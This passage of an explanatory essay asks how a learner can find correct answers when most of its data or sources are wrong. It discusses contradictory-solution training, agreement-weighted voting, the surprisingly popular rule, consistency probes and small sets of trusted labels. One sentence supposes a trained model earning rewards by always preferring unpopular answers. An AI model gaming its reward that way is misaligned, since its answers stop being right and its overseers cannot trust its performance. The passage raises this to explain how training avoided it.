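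This kind of learning can find the correct behaviour even where it is rare, which counting can't do, because one rule covers many inputs. Suppose drivers usually roll through one stop sign but stop at most others. A learner that considers only rules that treat all stop signs alike will learn to stop at every sign, including the one where stopping is rare. It succeeds because the correct behaviour follows a general pattern and the local error is an exception to it.

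### Models trained on contradictory solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether language models also favour answers that follow a pattern. The models were small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with a correct and an incorrect solution. The main set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation.

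In one version, a program introduced errors by changing a step at random, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in both versions.

The usual way to measure a preference is to compare the correct solution with one incorrect solution and see which the model considers more probable. This can be misleading. Suppose errors can take ten forms, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct one wins every comparison by 10 to 1 even though the model does not favour correct solutions overall. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that the error program could have produced, 12 per problem on average:

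share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that matches the frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The table also gives pair accuracy, the result of the usual comparison.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, scattered errors | Share, scattered errors | Share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
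| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models did favour correct solutions over scattered errors, and a second set of problems from a different generator gave a similar share, 59.4%. But the preference is modest, and pair accuracy exaggerates it about fourfold, putting it at 37 points above chance instead of 9.

Small models give some probability to strings that never occurred in training, which lowers the correct solution's share. The smaller models' low shares therefore don't mean that they favoured errors. On a related set of problems with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1%, while an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

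Models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution over one that followed the consistent false rule. The shares are a little below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When both solutions had the same length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. The kind of error also mattered when the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, picking the most probable token at each step. Models trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%.

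The preference for correct solutions persisted when scattered errors outnumbered them. With four errors for every correct solution, the correct one had a share of 36.1%, although matching the frequencies would give 20%. If the other 63.9% were split evenly among four errors, each would have about 16%, and greedy choice would pick the correct solution. With a consistent false rule, frequency decided the outcome. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. (Pair accuracy is a fair measure here, because the rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.)

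Errors can also be more predictable than they look. In a further experiment, the wrong answer was off by one of ten amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution a share of 43.1% to 44.7%, compared with 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were unpredictable. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one the rule selected. The lower share might also reflect less confidence in the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's data can't separate the two explanations.

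Krestnikov has withdrawn stronger claims made in an earlier version of the paper, including that models resist a false system more strongly when its description is longer. The main evidence for this was that pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. But the correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so accuracy rose because the errors' probability was split between two forms. In a second experiment, a single false rule was given increasingly long tables of constants, and the correct solution's share fell slightly instead of rising. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models prefer consistent errors to correct solutions and that they prefer correct solutions to scattered errors at every size. The title still refers to compression, but compression is now only the motivation for the experiments.

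The result for consistent rules has one exception. The shortest rule in the table-of-constants experiment added the same number to the first multiplication in every problem and left the other steps correct. Although this false rule is consistent, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no measured explanation, so it is unclear which kinds of false rule a model will learn as readily as the truth.

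This is a preprint by a single author. Even its largest models are small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The share can be measured only where a program can list every possible error, which in practice means artificial mathematics. The architecture may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older design scored only 51.2% against scattered errors. On Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", models preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs, but the two versions were not matched for length.

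The results fit what happens with popular myths, which are usually simple and consistent. Slowing down, looking both ways and driving on is also a simple, consistent rule, so a preference for such patterns would not help a driving model learn to come to a full stop.

### Judging sources by their agreement

If the same sources answer many questions, a learner can also estimate how reliable each source is and give the better ones more weight. The Dawid-Skene model is a well-known example. Counting votes, by contrast, treats all sources alike, and more votes only make a wrong majority more certain.

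It may seem impossible to measure reliability without an answer key, but under certain assumptions the rates of agreement are enough. Suppose three sources answer many yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. Two sources with accuracies x₁ and x₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = (1 + a₁a₂)/2, where a = 2x − 1

If the first and second sources agree on 66% of the questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%, then a₁a₂ = 0.32, a₁a₃ = 0.16 and a₂a₃ = 0.08. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and the first source is right 90% of the time. The second is right 70% of the time and the third 60%.

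But a₁ = −0.8 also solves the equation. The accuracies are then 10%, 30% and 40%, and the rates of agreement are the same. The learner has to assume the sources are better than guessing, which again amounts to choosing one of the two countries.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that with K possible answers and independent errors, the best weight for a source with accuracy x is ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). The three sources above get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The first outweighs the other two together, so it can overrule a majority.

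The researchers estimated the accuracy of four language models from their agreement with one another, then used these estimates to weight the models' answers when combining them. The combined answers were 90.4% accurate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 89.3% for a majority vote. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the method raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. It recovered some correct answers that had lost the majority vote to a shared error, but still got about three quarters of these questions wrong.

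The estimates fail if sources make the same mistakes for the same reason. Three websites that copy one mistaken reference book always agree, so the calculation gives each an accuracy of 100%. The estimates also fail if a source's reliability doesn't carry over from one question to another. A driver who has never run a red light may roll through every stop sign, and a generally excellent encyclopedia may repeat the myth about the brain.

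More complex methods don't always beat simpler ones, even when the sources are good. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a majority vote of eleven language models, and cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid and Skene's model with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators.

Agreement can be strong evidence when the sources really differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used consensus across different models to choose among 12 solutions written by one model. On the benchmark with the largest gain, this reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. The paper attributes the success to low correlation between the models' errors, and finds that shared errors limit it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no rule for combining answers without labels can recover the right answers that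 only some of its models gave. The improvement from 17.2% to 24.8% suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic.

### The surprisingly popular answer

When most people are wrong, the few who know better often know they are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a voting rule that uses this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

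Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that two thirds of people vote yes when Philadelphia is not the capital, and that 20 in 21 would if it were. People know both figures but not which situation they are in. Before they consider their own evidence, the odds are 7 to 5 in favour of yes.

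By Bayes' rule, somebody who votes yes is 2/3 confident in that answer. This person expects a yes vote of

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7

Somebody who votes no is 5/6 confident in that answer and expects the share of yes votes to be 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7. The average prediction is therefore about 81%, but only 67% vote yes. "No" is more popular than people predicted, so the rule picks it.

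A second question asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Two thirds of people vote yes, only one sixth would vote yes if it were not the capital, and the initial odds are 2 to 1 against it being the capital.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
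| Right answer | No | Yes |

Because the two questions have identical votes and confidences but opposite right answers, no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. No learner can tell the two countries apart for the same reason. The predictions provide the information needed to distinguish the two questions.

These figures come from an idealised model, but the rule also worked in surveys. RetailWire quotes McCoy as saying that only a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered that Philadelphia was not Pennsylvania's capital, and the predicted share was apparently lower, at 23%. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with reductions of 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

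The art prices show how a majority can be biased against rare answers even when every voter reasons sensibly. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price for an unfamiliar work, and a vote counts this shared knowledge again for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a high enough price range, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

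The rule assumes that an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and that people have a reasonable idea of how others vote. If they have no idea and predict an even split, the rule picks the majority answer, as the economist Aurelien Baillon notes in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. This may explain the small gain on general knowledge, where the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions. The rule can also reward a false belief that is more common than people realise. If 12% of people believe a conspiracy theory and the average prediction is 5%, the theory counts as surprisingly popular.

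The rule can't use recordings of driving because they contain no predictions about other drivers, but text sometimes contains predictions about other people's answers. Someone who writes "Contrary to popular belief, people use virtually all of their brain" gives an answer and also predicts that most people would answer differently. In principle, a learner could collect such sentences and give their answers more weight.

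Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to groups of language models. They calculated the predictions from how the models' answers had matched on other questions, instead of asking the models for them. In a simulation with two possible answers and four independent models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote.

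One of their examples, in which two models are always right and the other two guess, helps to explain why. If both guesses are wrong, the vote is tied. The two reliable models always agree, so the rule discounts their matching votes as unsurprising and picks the wrong answer. Ai and colleagues' inverse version calculates each prediction from the answers that the other models did not give, which gives these matching votes extra weight instead. It was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation, but on the MMLU questions with shared wrong answers it raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 18.7%.

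The simulation does not fairly test the original rule on shared misconceptions, the problem Prelec and colleagues set out to solve. Its errors are independent, so no wrong answer attracts most of the models for a common reason. Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of this systematic bias than human crowds. In the Colombian law test, however, models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

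### Logical consistency

A set of true statements can't contradict itself, so contradictions are a sign of error. In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt used this idea to look for truth inside language models, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each yes/no question into two statements, one for each answer. A small classifier then read the model's hidden states and gave the statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Unlike the internal-state classifiers that learn from labelled answers, this one learned by minimising

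(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the classifier from giving both statements 0.5.

A classifier that gives every true statement 0.95 and every false one 0.05 has a low loss of 0.0025. A classifier that does the opposite has the same loss, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true", which they can do with a few known answers.

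Other properties that also split statements into opposites are harder to rule out. A classifier could learn whether most people believe a statement. It would then give 0.95 to the false claim that people use ten per cent of their brains and 0.05 to its denial, which is consistent because the two sum to 1. The method works only if the classifier finds truth first, and the loss does not guarantee this.

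Later work raised doubts about such classifiers in general. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common methods of reading truth from internal states did not give reliable results that carried over to new settings. Some did worse than asking the model directly. The paper also found that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically, and have a third kind of signal for statements that are neither. This is a difficulty for a method that treats the falsehood of one statement as the truth of its opposite.

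Checking a model's answers for consistency has a similar weakness, because the answers can be consistent but wrong. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) describes a test in which models write true and false statements about films and books, then judge them without seeing the original labels. A model that can't identify its own lies is inconsistent. But the paper notes that this test alone would not expose a model that is inaccurate and self-consistent.

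Consistency becomes more informative when a claim must fit with many others. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, problems with a consistent false rule also included checks that depended on other kinds of calculation. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov didn't measure the share in this case, so some of the increase may come from how pair accuracy works.

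A model can also combine facts to reach answers that none of its sources gave. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the writings of simulated specialists, then asked questions that required combining a fact from one specialist with a fact from another. The model answered 34% correctly, or more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. The specialists in this experiment made no errors, but sound reasoning from a misconception leads to further false answers.

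### Evidence from outside the records

An observation can help tell country A from country B only if it is more likely in one than in the other. For example, police in country A fine drivers for rolling and police in country B fine them for stopping, so even a few fines would be enough to tell which country the records came from.

Crashes can also help identify correct behaviour, if "correct" means safe rather than lawful, but learning from them takes much more data. Suppose full stops lead to one crash per million approaches and rolls lead to two. Full stops make up 0.5% of the records, so a billion approaches include 5 million full stops and about five crashes after them. If stopping were no safer than rolling, there would be about ten. Chance could produce much of that difference. Drivers who always stop are also probably more careful in other ways, which would make stopping look safer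 than it is.

An experiment solves both problems. If a test fleet stops fully on a randomly chosen half of its approaches, 20 million approaches include 10 million stops, and the drivers' habits no longer affect the comparison. A learner can run such experiments in a simulator without endangering anyone, but the results then depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

Labelling takes much less work when an explicit rule exists. A single rule in the traffic code, that the wheels must stop turning, is enough to label all 1,000 recordings once somebody has translated it into measurements and decided on exceptions. Most questions in language have no such rule.

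The remaining option is to use a small number of trusted labels, from an expert or a careful check. If only two patterns are possible and they disagree about a case, one reliable label for that case is enough to identify the correct pattern. More labels are needed if they can be wrong. If an expert is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, each label in favour of the full stop multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Even a learner that began with odds of 199 to 1 in favour of rolling would give the full stop a probability of about 79% after three such labels and 97% after four.

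The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidate rules. Angluin and Laird show that (1/ε) · ln(N/δ) error-free labels are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to narrow N rules down to ones that are wrong on at most a share ε of cases. For a maximum error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, this is about 100 labels for 1,000 rules and about 170 for a million. The unlabelled records can still show which patterns exist, so labels are needed only to choose between them.

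A few labels can also show which method of combining answers to trust. Hossain and colleagues found that the better voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most of the judging models or concentrated in a smaller group. They therefore recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read several candidate solutions and write a final answer, rewarding it when that answer passed a check. The model outperformed majority voting on several benchmarks, and the skill carried over to solutions from stronger models than those it had trained on.

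Zhao and colleagues mixed hard questions, where the correct answer was in the minority, with easy ones, where the majority was right. A learner trained only on the hard questions could earn its rewards by always preferring unpopular answers, which would make it wrong on the easy ones.

The same danger applies to any small set of labels. Suppose a full stop is labelled correct at three stop signs where most drivers only slowed down. These labels fit the rule "stop at every stop sign", but also "stop at every painted line" and "do whatever most drivers don't do". Following the second rule would mean stopping unnecessarily at a give-way line on an empty road. Following the third would mean driving through a red light, because most drivers stop there. All three rules match every label, so the labels give the learner no basis for choosing between them in new cases.

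More labels of the same kind don't help. A label for the red light would eliminate the third rule, and one for the give-way line would eliminate the second, so it is best to label cases where the remaining rules would lead to different actions. Somebody has to think of the rules, or at least notice these cases. Angluin and Laird's guarantee also covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones. They point out that the customs official's rule might not work on travellers elsewhere in the country.
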